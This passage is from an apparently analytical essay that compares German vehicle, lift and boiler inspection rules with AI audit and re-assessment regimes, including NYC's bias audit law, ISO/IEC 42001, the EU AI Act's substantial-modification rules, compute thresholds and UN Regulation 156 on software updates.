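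Shorter intervals do not prevent failures either. Buses have a main inspection every year and, after their first year, safety inspections in between. But Auto-Medienportal reports that 19.2 percent of the buses inspected in 2024 and 2025 had significant or dangerous defects, 5.1 percentage points more than in the previous bus report. One in ten fails only a year after its first registration. The TÜV-Verband reports in *Jedes fünfte Nutzfahrzeug fällt bei der Hauptuntersuchung durch* that about one in five commercial vehicles also fails. These vehicles are used much more heavily than private cars, and they might be in even worse condition if engineers inspected them less often.

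Vehicle inspections are falling behind car technology. Hesse reports that engineers currently do little more than look at an electric car's high-voltage battery. The TÜV-Verband wants them to examine the battery's electrical safety more fully, along with driver assistance systems and software versions. Software checks are thus still expanding in the inspection system that people propose as a model for AI.

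### Whether inspections prevent accidents

When a vehicle fails inspection, an engineer has found a defect that the owner usually then repairs, but that defect might not have caused an accident. Researchers have tried to measure how inspections affect accidents in several ways, with different results.

The best-designed study, *An experimental evaluation of the effects of periodic motor vehicle inspection on accident rates* (Fosser, 1992), randomly assigned 204,000 cars in Norway to three groups. About 46,000 were inspected every year for three years, another 46,000 were inspected once in that time, and 112,000 were not inspected. Inspected cars were in better technical condition, but accident rates did not differ between the three groups. Because assignment was random, careful owners could not have distorted the comparison by having their cars inspected more often.

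Norway introduced regular inspections in the 1990s as part of its agreement with the EU. *Effects on accidents of periodic motor vehicle inspection in Norway* (Christensen and Elvik, 2007) combined inspection records with accident data from a large insurance company. Cars with technical defects had more accidents, and inspections greatly reduced the number of defects, but inspections had no detectable effect on the accident rate.

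Christensen and Elvik suggest two explanations for this puzzle. Drivers may adapt, for example by driving more cautiously when they know the brakes are poor and less cautiously once a garage has repaired them. Or the defects may partly be a sign of careless owners, who would have more accidents in any car and would not become more careful after a repair.

*An evaluation of costs and benefits of a vehicle periodic inspection scheme with six-monthly inspections compared to annual inspections* (Keall and Newstead, 2013) estimated the effect of doubling inspection frequency in New Zealand, where cars at the time needed an inspection every year until they were six years old and every six months after that. Keall and Newstead linked the more frequent inspections to 13.5 percent fewer safety-related faults and 8 percent fewer injury crashes, though the crash estimate is very uncertain, with a 95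 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 15 percent. The extra inspections cost motorists about NZ$500 million a year, and Keall and Newstead concluded that the safety benefits were very unlikely to be worth that much.

The US state of New Jersey stopped requiring safety inspections for passenger cars in 2010. Hoagland and Woolley (2018), in *It's No Accident*, compared the state's accidents after the change with those of a "synthetic" New Jersey, a weighted mix of other states whose earlier accident record resembled New Jersey's. Accidents due to car failure did not become significantly more frequent or more severe.

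These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Keall and Newstead compared frequent inspections with very frequent ones, whereas Hoagland and Woolley examined what happened when a single state ended inspections. Technical failures also cause only a small share of accidents, so even a perfect inspection could remove only a few percent of the total, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. All four studies are consistent with a small benefit, but a large one would not fit the Norwegian experiment.

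The same uncertainty affects current policy. EU law requires a car's first test within four years and then one every two years, so Germany's rule is stricter only for the first test. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed yearly tests for cars and vans more than ten years old. According to a statement in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), the aim is to reduce accidents and victims by one percent. That would save lives across the EU, but none of these studies could have detected such a small reduction reliably. In December 2025 the member states' transport ministers agreed on a negotiating position that kept the minimum requirement for older cars at one test every two years. The change can become law only if the ministers and the European Parliament agree on it.

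New Zealand, by contrast, replaced six-monthly inspections with yearly ones for most cars in 2014, and in 2026 it moved to lengthen the intervals again.

The studies are a reason not to judge an AI audit regime by the number of defects it finds. Audits may improve AI systems without reducing harm if the harm comes mostly from how people use them. But one of Christensen and Elvik's explanations, that drivers compensate for defects, probably applies less to AI. Drivers can often feel that their brakes are weak and slow down, whereas a job applicant has no way to notice that a recruitment model has become less accurate, and even an expert user may not know that an update has changed it. People can't compensate for faults they are unaware of, so finding such faults might prevent more harm in AI than on the road.

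### How long an inspection result remains true

A simple calculation shows how the right interval depends on the speed of change. A change is relevant if it makes the last inspection result wrong, such as a brake failure in a car or an update to an AI system that alters the error rate the auditor measured. Suppose relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and an inspector comes every T years.

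If changes are independent of one another and the average rate stays constant, the probability that no relevant change has happened t years after an inspection is e^(−λt). Just after the inspection, this probability is 1, and it then falls steadily until the next one. Its average over the whole interval from 0 to T is the share of the time for which the inspected state still holds:

share = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

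With λ = 0.1, a relevant change happens about once in ten years. If an inspector comes every two years, λT is 0.2 and the latest inspection describes the current state about 91 percent of the time. With λ = 4, a change happens about once a quarter, and a yearly inspection describes the current state only about 25 percent of the time.

| Average rate of change | Every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months | Every month |
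|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years (λ = 0.1) | 91% | 95% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Once a year (λ = 1) | 43% | 63% | 79% | 96% |
| Four times a year (λ = 4) | 12% | 25% | 43% | 85% |

To keep the share at 90 percent, λT must be about 0.215. That allows an interval of just over two years at λ = 0.1, but only about 20 days, or roughly 18 audits a year, at λ = 4.

These rates are illustrative. The lower one is plausible for vehicles. If one in ten new buses fails its first inspection after a year, defects serious enough to fail a bus occur about 0.1 times per year. The true rate is probably higher, because operators repair some defects before the engineer sees them. The rate of four per year represents an AI system with a relevant update each quarter, though real systems may change much more or less often.

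How often a system needs re-inspection also depends on what the auditor is measuring. Facchini's finding that models favour founders from elite universities would stay true for longer than any estimate of the size of that preference. An auditor could check for the preference once a year and still need to measure its size each time the model is replaced.

The weakest assumption is that changes happen at random. This may be reasonable for a brake hose, but companies choose when to release updates. Suppose a provider releases a new version on the first day of every quarter. A yearly audit on 2 January would describe the current version for about three months, and one on 31 December for a single day. The same yearly interval gives very different results depending on whether the auditor knows the release dates.

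An auditor who came after every release would need only four visits a year, instead of the 18 that the formula requires to keep results current 90 percent of the time, and the results would be current almost all the time. Fixed intervals are therefore an inefficient way to keep an audit up to date when a system changes in separate, known steps. They are more useful against changes that nobody announces, such as drift or an undisclosed update. They also limit the damage when someone fails to report a change.

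### New York City's yearly bias audit

The AI rule most like the main inspection is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It applies to software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, for instance by scoring applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the audit's date and a summary of its results, and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

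The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an audit is valid even if the tool's result is very poor. In the main inspection, by contrast, a vehicle with a serious defect does not get a sticker.

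The law also does not require a new audit when the tool changes. If a supplier replaces the model a month after the audit, the employer can rely on the old result for another eleven months. The audit's calculations normally use historical data from employers' use of the tool, so the figures may describe a version that was no longer in use by the day of the audit.

Few employers appear to have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Many may not use such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool does not help "substantially" enough to count. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the rule.

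New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. It relies mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible department had received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's hotline, operators failed to send three quarters of the calls to the right department. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors identified at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

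New York has no equivalent of the German sticker, which lets anyone see that an inspection is overdue. Job applicants often do not know that software has scored them, so they have no reason to complain about a missing audit. A public register listing each tool in use and the date of its last audit would make overdue audits easier to spot than a summary on an employer's website does.

### Certificates for organisations and systems

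Audits are more frequent under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation develops or uses AI. Certification is voluntary and follows a three-year cycle. After the initial audit, the certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year, the first within twelve months. Before the three years end, it carries out a fuller audit to decide whether to renew the certificate.

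A surveillance audit covers only part of the management system. The auditors might examine how the organisation handled complaints, what its internal audits found and whether it followed its procedure when it last replaced a model, but they do not necessarily test the model. An organisation can therefore hold a valid certificate while one of its systems performs badly.

A yearly visit makes more sense for auditing an organisation than for inspecting a single model. Procedures and responsibilities usually change more slowly than software, so λ is lower. The evidence also remains valid when a model is replaced, because the auditors examined how the organisation manages replacements rather than one set of weights. Such an audit can help show whether an operator would notice and test a change, but it cannot replace the test.

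The EU AI Act sets the longest intervals. When a notified body certifies a high-risk AI system, Article 44 limits the certificate to four years for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to five years for AI in products covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The notified body can extend the certificate by up to the same length each time, but only after reassessing the system. While the certificate is valid, the notified body must also audit the provider's quality management system periodically, and it may run additional tests on the AI system during these audits. The Act does not state how often the audits must take place.

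The time limit on certificates in Article 44 cannot trigger a re-audit of most stand-alone high-risk systems, because their providers may assess them without a notified body and so never receive a certificate. These systems include the recruitment software for which New York requires a yearly audit.

Where a certificate does exist, its four-year period is long for software, but the Act also requires providers to have certain modifications assessed when they make them. If expiry were the only trigger for re-inspection, a system with the illustrative rate of four relevant changes a year would remain in its inspected state for only about 6 percent of the period.

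## Re-inspection after a modification

Inspection after each relevant change works only if the law defines which changes are relevant and somebody notices when such a change occurs. German law uses one definition for cars and another for lifts and boilers, while the EU AI Act takes its definition from European product law.

### When a car loses its permit

Under Section 19(2) of the StVZO, a modification cancels a car's operating permit if it changes the kind of vehicle, is likely to endanger road users, or worsens exhaust emissions or noise. *Fragen zur Auslegung des § 19 StVZO* (2018), a legal analysis by the German parliament's research service, explains the procedure.

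The permit lapses automatically, without any authority having to decide or even know about the change. The owner may then drive the car on public roads only on trips needed to get a new permit. An officially recognised expert examines whether the changed car still meets the construction rules, and if it does, the authority grants a new permit. The car's registration is a separate official act and remains valid in the meantime. If the expert finds that the car does not meet the rules, the registration authority can set a deadline for repairs and, as a last resort, ban the car from the road.

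The Munich administrative court's *Außerbetriebsetzung eines Kfz* (2026) concerns a BMW whose owner had fitted a sportier bonnet and boot lid. Police noticed the parts at a traffic check in September 2025, and the owner had no approval papers for either. The district authority gave him 14 days to take the car off the road, apply for a new permit or report that he had sold it. He took it off the road and had TÜV SÜD examine it in October. He then asked the court to suspend the order, arguing that the parts were original BMW parts and that the car complied with the rules again.

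The court refused in January 2026. It held that a danger must be probable, not merely possible, and that this one was probable because the bonnet could come loose at speed. Even the owner's expert had written in a report that the changes could be expected to endanger other road users. The permit had therefore lapsed when the owner fitted the parts, and a later examination could not revive it. The court added that keeping the car off the road would be disproportionate if it now met the requirements, but the owner still had to submit the report and apply for a new permit.

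The rule took effect without an official decision, but enforcing it depended on police officers noticing modifications such as an unusual bonnet. Nobody can tell at a glance that a model has been retrained, so a similar rule for AI would need a record of changes that an authority can check.

The district authority also pointed out that refitting the old parts does not make a permit valid again. This makes sense for a car, since the owner may have refitted them badly. But an AI operator can restore the old weights exactly and prove it by comparing the files. A re-audit regime could therefore reinstate an earlier approval when the old weights are restored, provided the instructions, filters and settings are also back in their audited state.

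### Which changes count

A "change" in the legal sense is a deliberate alteration. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, wear, faults, accident damage and professional repairs do not count. A software update can count, even if the manufacturer installs it. Only the altered car loses its permit, while the type approval and the other cars built under it are unaffected. Otherwise one owner could cancel the permits of a whole series by modifying a single car. By contrast, a provider that changes a hosted model changes it for every customer.

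The research service doubted that a permit lapses when an authority has ordered the update, because the order implies that the changed car will comply. This reasoning would be risky for AI. An authority might order a provider to remove a bias, but it would probably not specify the new weights. Retraining a model to correct one fault can also create another, so a re-audit would still be worthwhile.

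Lawyers also disagree about what counts as worse exhaust. Carbon dioxide has no legal limit for an individual car, but it affects the vehicle tax. The research service considered whether the permit lapses when the car emits more of any gas, only when it emits more of a gas that has a limit, or when the increase has some other legal consequence, such as a higher tax. It leaned towards the second reading, because the rule is meant to keep cars within the construction rules. Owners must report changes that affect the tax anyway, so the authority can correct the papers without a new inspection.

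AI audits raise the same problem. Retraining almost always makes a model slightly worse on some measure, so a rule that required re-inspection after any decline would apply to nearly every retraining. A rule that required it only after a breach of a legal limit would seldom apply, because the AI Act sets no general limit on error rates. However, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. A workable rule would require re-inspection when a change brings accuracy below the declared figure. If a change improves accuracy, the provider could simply correct the figure.

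### Changes to lifts, boilers and cranes

For installations, the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health uses one broad test instead of three grounds. If a change affects the safety of the equipment, section 15 of the ordinance, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires an inspection before the installation returns to service. Repairs can meet this test, although they do not cancel a car's permit. The operator decides whether a change meets the test. For some changes to large steam boilers, including changes in how they operate, the operator also needs permission from the state authority.

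Inspectors check whether the technical documents are complete and plausible, and whether the changed installation is safe in its location. They do not have to repeat checks already made and documented in a conformity assessment. According to Umweltbundesamt's *§ 14 Prüfung vor Inbetriebnahme*, a commentary on an older version of the ordinance, an approved inspection body must carry out the inspection after a substantial change, but a competent person may examine certain parts, such as simple pressure vessels.

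A broad test catches changes that lawmakers did not foresee, but it leaves operators unsure which changes it covers. In slides for TÜV SÜD, Gruner (2015) noted that an expert must inspect a crane after a change, although no exact definition of "change" exists. Crane operators have worked with this uncertainty for years, but they can usually see which part a mechanic has replaced. An engineer can then calculate how the new part affects the load, whereas nobody can do such a calculation for a retrained model.

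### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act has a similarly broad test, but it exempts changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), any other change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The requirements include risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same company keeps using the system.

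The company that modifies a system is responsible for the modification. Under the AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought becomes the provider of the modified system, with the provider's duties. The original provider must supply the information and technical access needed for the new assessment. Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) notes that the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about the modification.

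Under Annex VII, the provider of a system certified by a notified body must tell that body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. It also reviews changes to the provider's quality management system. This part of the Act is the closest to German practice, since an independent examiner sees the change and judges how much to re-examine.

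Most stand-alone high-risk AI systems have no outside examiner. The provider decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself. A car owner must also first judge whether a new bonnet invalidates the car's permit, but if it does, an expert has to write the report. An AI provider that wants to avoid the cost of a new assessment therefore has a reason to classify a change as routine.

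The concept comes from the Commission's *Blue Guide*, which explains EU product rules in general. As CERRE summarises it, a modified product counts as new if it meets three criteria together:

1. The modification alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
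3. A company supplies the modified product to others or puts it into service.

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification does not mention a higher risk. Read literally, it could cover an unplanned update that makes a system more accurate, because the update affects how the system meets the accuracy requirement. Under the *Blue Guide*, such an update would be substantial only if it also created a new hazard or raised the risk. Applying the *Blue Guide*'s criterion to AI would spare providers many assessments, but they would have to show that the risk had not risen for any affected group.

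The *Blue Guide* also exempts a provider from repeating tests or rewriting documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. A new bonnet on a car fairly clearly leaves the brakes unchanged. With machine learning, the exemption is safest to use for changes outside the model, such as a new layout for the screen on which recruiters see a ranking. Retraining can alter every weight in a model at once, so a provider cannot tell from where the change was made which behaviour has stayed the same. It would have to run at least a short version of each test to find out which full tests it could skip.

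### The new dates

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postpones the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The regulation also moves machinery to a separate list, so the requirements for AI in machines will come through the EU's machinery rules.

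The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE. Providers planning their updates for 2028 have had to work from the definition, the *Blue Guide* and guidance on related laws.

The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that reached the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's recitals treat such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The only exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

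A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as nobody changes it significantly. This gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems. Drift in such a tool would not trigger an assessment either, whereas German cars with an old type approval still need regular main inspections.

### A hiring tool and five changes

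Schnurr applies the definition to a hypothetical case. A retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications, and the conformity assessment covers ranking candidates for entry-level jobs in its shops. Later the personnel department also uses the system to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers this a likely substantial modification if the changes were not anticipated in the first assessment, because the system now evaluates employees as well as applicants and processes kinds of data it was not tested on.

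He then describes four variants, each with one change, and leaves them largely open. In one, the retailer uses the unchanged tool for every job it advertises, such as accountant or manager. But the tool was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and nobody knows whether it can rank accountants. This is a substantial modification if the intended purpose is read strictly, but not if it is read more loosely as recruitment. The strict reading fits the German approach better, since a private car that becomes a taxi needs an inspection every year, even if the car itself hasn't changed.

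Routine retraining is harder to classify. The personnel department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how its performance differs between demographic groups. Retraining resembles a professional car repair, which German law exempts, because it is meant to keep the tool working as before. But a developer has to test a retrained model to learn what it does, whereas the properties of a new brake pad are known in advance. The exemption should therefore depend on a test result. If the provider foresaw the retraining in the first assessment and the model stays within the limits set there, the change is not substantial.

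In another variant, the retailer uses the vendor's settings page to change the weight of each criterion in a candidate's score and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same. Suppose that the tool selected 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at the old cut-off, and selects 60 men and 54 women at the new one. The impact ratio for women, the measure used in New York's bias audits, rises from 0.75 to 0.90. With different scores, it could have fallen. An auditor who checked only the model would have missed the change. Since the vendor built the settings page, the vendor could have had the whole permitted range of settings assessed at the start. Only a setting outside that range would then need a new assessment.

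In the fourth variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. This variant has the strongest case for a new assessment. Facchini's comparisons showed that replacing a model can change the pattern of preferences. As the provider of the hiring tool, the vendor is responsible even if it relies on a hosted model and did not choose the replacement.

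The answers all depend on how the provider first described the system, which CERRE points out is a strategic choice. A provider that has its tool assessed for "recruitment" will face fewer reassessments than one that specifies entry-level shop jobs, but it should have to prove more at the start. If assessors accept a broad description after testing only a narrow use, the provider gets fewer reassessments without supplying the additional proof. The breadth of the stated purpose should therefore be one of an auditor's main checks.

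Schnurr recommends generally exempting routine updates from the rule so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. He also recognises the danger of leniency, so he suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. His paper appeared in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others. Companies like these would benefit from a lenient rule, though he alone is responsible for the paper's content.

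If a provider treats any loss of accuracy below one percentage point as routine, ten updates that each reduce accuracy by half a point will lower it by five points without triggering a re-inspection. The provider could avoid this by comparing each new version with the version originally assessed, as well as with the one it replaces. The cumulative loss would then reach the limit at the second update.

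### Four systems in one hospital

In another of CERRE's invented cases, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and its suggestions are more cautious for high-risk patients. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse, with tighter thresholds for those A has classed as high-risk. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's results.

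The vendor of system A updates it with data from a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so on its own it is probably not a substantial modification. But systems B and C were tested with A's old scores. Suppose A classes patients as high-risk above 10 percent, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 12 to 8 percent. System C then applies its looser threshold and raises the alarm later than it would have before the update. The new estimate may be correct, but nobody has tested whether C's looser threshold is safe for patients like this one.

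Nobody has modified C, so its vendor has no reason to reassess it. The vendor of A can show that its product has improved. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, but it may have no contractual right to any of the four vendors' test data. Schnurr asks who should be responsible in such a case and leaves the answer to future guidance.

German rules for installations suggest a way to handle a change to one machine learning system that feeds results to others. An engineer who inspects a lift after a change examines the lift as it stands in the building, and the operator must arrange the inspection whichever company supplied the new part. A hospital could have the same duty for its machine learning systems. It would keep a list of which system feeds which, and when one of them changed, it would test the systems that receive its results, using recorded patient data, before the new version went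 live. The vendor of the changed system would have to announce the update early enough for these tests and let the hospital run the old and new versions side by side.

### When a changed system is still the same system

A new assessment is due when a modified system legally counts as new, so the Act has to distinguish a new system from an old one that has changed. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act contains only part of what is needed to do this.

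One of his examples is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness towards older patients and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many doctors believe it is now a different one, partly because its explanations have become useless when they talk to patients' families, and they want a full reassessment. Twelve healthcare institutions have bought licences, so the dispute affects more than one hospital.

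Under Ferrario's criterion, a system remains the same over time if it keeps its technical function, its "trustworthiness profile" and its trustworthiness level. The profile is the documented set of commitments about properties such as accuracy, fairness and explanations, and the level measures how well the system fulfils them at a given moment. In the hospital example, the function is unchanged, but the fairness rules and the new explanations alter the profile. Unless the provider had planned these changes, the result is a new system.

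He finds that the Act already follows this logic for changes over time, since the first assessment sets a baseline and a substantial modification departs from it. But the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. This becomes a problem once the twelve institutions' copies diverge, because a fault or an audit result at one may not apply to the others. The Act mostly leaves such questions to technical standards and to the laws for particular products.

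The criterion helps in disputes because the parties have to name the commitment that has changed. Taken literally, though, it is too strict. Two measurements of a system's performance almost never agree exactly, so nearly every update would create a new system. Auditors would have to allow some tolerance, but then version 2 could count as the same system as version 1, and version 3 as the same system as version 2, even though version 3 is too far from version 1 to count as the same. A single overall level can also hide a loss of fairness behind a gain in accuracy. Ferrario presents his framework as a conceptual aid, not a tested procedure.

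German vehicle law separates a car's identity from its approval. A car keeps its identification number however much its owner modifies it, and the authority asks only whether the permit is still valid. Similarly, each installed copy of an AI system could have a permanent number and a separate record of the versions it has run, with the approval attached to a version. The hospital would then need to know which version of its triage system the assessment covered and what had changed since, without having to decide whether it was still the same system.

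Even keeping this record requires a clear idea of what has changed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 legal and technical documents and finds that the boundary between a model and a system is often unclear. It proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, while the system also includes the parts that handle inputs and outputs. On this definition, adding a filter or rewriting the instructions changes the system, whereas fine-tuning changes the model. The distinction matters legally because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers separate duties.

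AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, can change without a new release because they may store memories of earlier tasks and adjust their behaviour to what worked. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) ask when such adaptation goes beyond what the provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, such an agent can be used only if its changes can be recorded, since no modification trigger could work without that record.

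### Compute as a trigger

For general-purpose models, regulators and developers have tried to replace such judgements with numbers, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Nannini and colleagues explain that, under the AI Act, models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP count as posing systemic risk, and their providers have additional duties.

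A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can become the provider of the resulting model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

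A common estimate shows how high this threshold is. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens, a large collection of specialist text, takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A company could fine-tune the model this way every day for 400 years, and the total would still be below the threshold.

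The rule is easy to apply, because a company can calculate the compute before it starts, without running tests. But it doesn't cover the changes that most customers make. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Removing a filter or giving the model access to a bank account takes no training compute. Conversely, a company might spend a lot of compute teaching a model a few more languages without making it noticeably more dangerous.

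For comparison, an owner who changes a car's rated engine power must report it to the registration authority, according to the list of reportable changes published by Stadt Gerlingen, a town near Stuttgart. If the power has increased, an expert judges whether the brakes and tyres are adequate for it, because the increase alone does not prove that the car is dangerous.

Engine power has a physical link to harm. At high speed, most of the power goes into overcoming air resistance, and the power needed rises with the cube of the speed. Doubling the power therefore raises a car's top speed by about 26 percent and the energy of a crash at that speed by about 59 percent. No comparable formula predicts how much more harm a model could do after additional training. Compute is a reasonable first filter for entirely new models, because models trained with far more of it have generally been more capable.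 For modifications, it is a worse guide to risk than engine power, because some of the most dangerous modifications need almost no compute.

Developers used compute in a similar way when they began to schedule their own safety tests in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's first framework called for new evaluations whenever "effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms, had more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy set a factor of four, and Google DeepMind's aimed for a factor of six. The spread suggests that none of them had a firm basis for its number. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress, and these tests catch improvements that use little compute. All three companies have since revised these documents. OpenAI's April 2025 version described some triggers in words, such as a significant change in how it deploys a model, if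 the change means that an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applies.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also relies mainly on descriptions. Signatories with the most advanced models must send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reason to believe this explanation no longer holds, for instance because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the provider's own change to the model prompts the update, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

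This combination is closer to the German treatment of boilers than any compute threshold, because it pairs an open test for changes that affect safety with a maximum interval. However, the provider decides whether its own change meets the test, as with most high-risk systems under the AI Act. Compute could still serve as a reporting trigger, like engine power. A provider that exceeded a set amount of compute would have to inform the authority, which would then decide whether to order new tests.

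## Changes approved in advance

If every relevant change needs its own inspection, owners and providers have to wait for an examiner each time, even for changes they knew about long beforehand. German vehicle law avoids much of this delay by having an expert examine a car part once, after which owners may fit it under stated conditions. UN rules on vehicle software and US rules on medical AI also move part of the assessment to before the change is made.

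### Parts with their own permit

Fitting sports suspension or wider wheels would normally cancel a car's operating permit, because parts that do not suit the car could endanger other road users. Section 19(3) of the StVZO makes an exception for parts that have their own approval. The KBA can grant a general permit for a single part, such as a wheel, and an owner who fits the part according to its instructions keeps the car's permit.

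Some of these approvals take effect only if an engineer promptly inspects the fitted part. This inspection takes much less work than the full report needed for a new operating permit. The engineer checks that the part is the approved one, that the approval covers the car and that the part is fitted properly. The driver must then carry the papers, unless the registration certificate lists the part.

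Manufacturers could also sell parts with a parts certificate (*Teilegutachten*), a testing organisation's report that was not an official permit. An engineer always had to inspect these parts after fitting. The Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Änderung straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2024), a draft regulation from two federal ministries, abolished the certificates, which dated from a regulation of December 1993. The German states wanted to end the procedure because they had found so many faulty certificates on the market.

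A national type approval for parts, which the KBA can revoke, replaces the certificates. Autoservicepraxis (2025) reports that 19 June 2025 was the last day for issuing or extending a certificate, and that owners can use existing ones for these inspections until 19 June 2028. After that, a certificate will help only with an individual approval, according to Qualität ist Mehrwert's *Ab Juni 2025 Teiletypgenehmigung ersetzt Teilegutachten*. The change does not affect parts already fitted.

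The new approvals are still narrow. *Gutachten zur TTG Nr. 100214 nach §22 StVZO*, the expert report for one 17-inch wheel, lists the permitted tyre sizes, each with its own conditions. The car's mandatory systems, such as tyre-pressure monitoring, must keep working with the new wheels. If the tyre size is missing from the car's papers, the owner must usually have the registration office correct them.

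A wheel's approval carries conditions because the expert tested the wheel in particular combinations. A wheel that fits a standard car may rub against the bodywork if the owner has also lowered the suspension. Even when each part has a valid approval, the car's permit lapses if two modifications affect each other in a way likely to cause danger, and an engineer has to examine them together. Two updates to connected AI systems can interact in the same way.

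### Certifying how a manufacturer handles updates

An expert can examine a wheel before approving it, but a manufacturer may write a software update years after the car's type approval. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, therefore also covers how manufacturers prepare and deliver updates. The EU has added the regulation to its type-approval requirements, according to its legal database, EUR-Lex.

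A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for checking, delivering and recording updates. According to the English text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the approval authority or a testing laboratory assesses these procedures. The certificate is valid for at most three years, and renewing it requires another positive assessment. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, describes its checks between assessments as continuous on its page *Software updates*.

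If a manufacturer's certificate expires, its existing type approvals remain valid, including those for cars already on the road, but it cannot obtain new ones. An AI regime would need a similar distinction. If a provider's management certificate lapsed, immediately switching off a working hospital system might do more harm than leaving it on while an auditor checked it.

The manufacturer has to assess every update before release. It must establish whether the update:

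- affects a system with type approval, such as the brakes or steering
- adds, changes or switches on a function that the car did not have when it was approved
- makes earlier test results inapplicable
- affects other systems that the car needs to operate safely

It must also identify which other systems depend on the updated one, and confirm that the update is compatible with the latest known configuration of each car that will receive it. The hospital with four connected AI systems would benefit from both duties, because the vendor of the risk model would have to find out that the ward alarm uses the model's scores.

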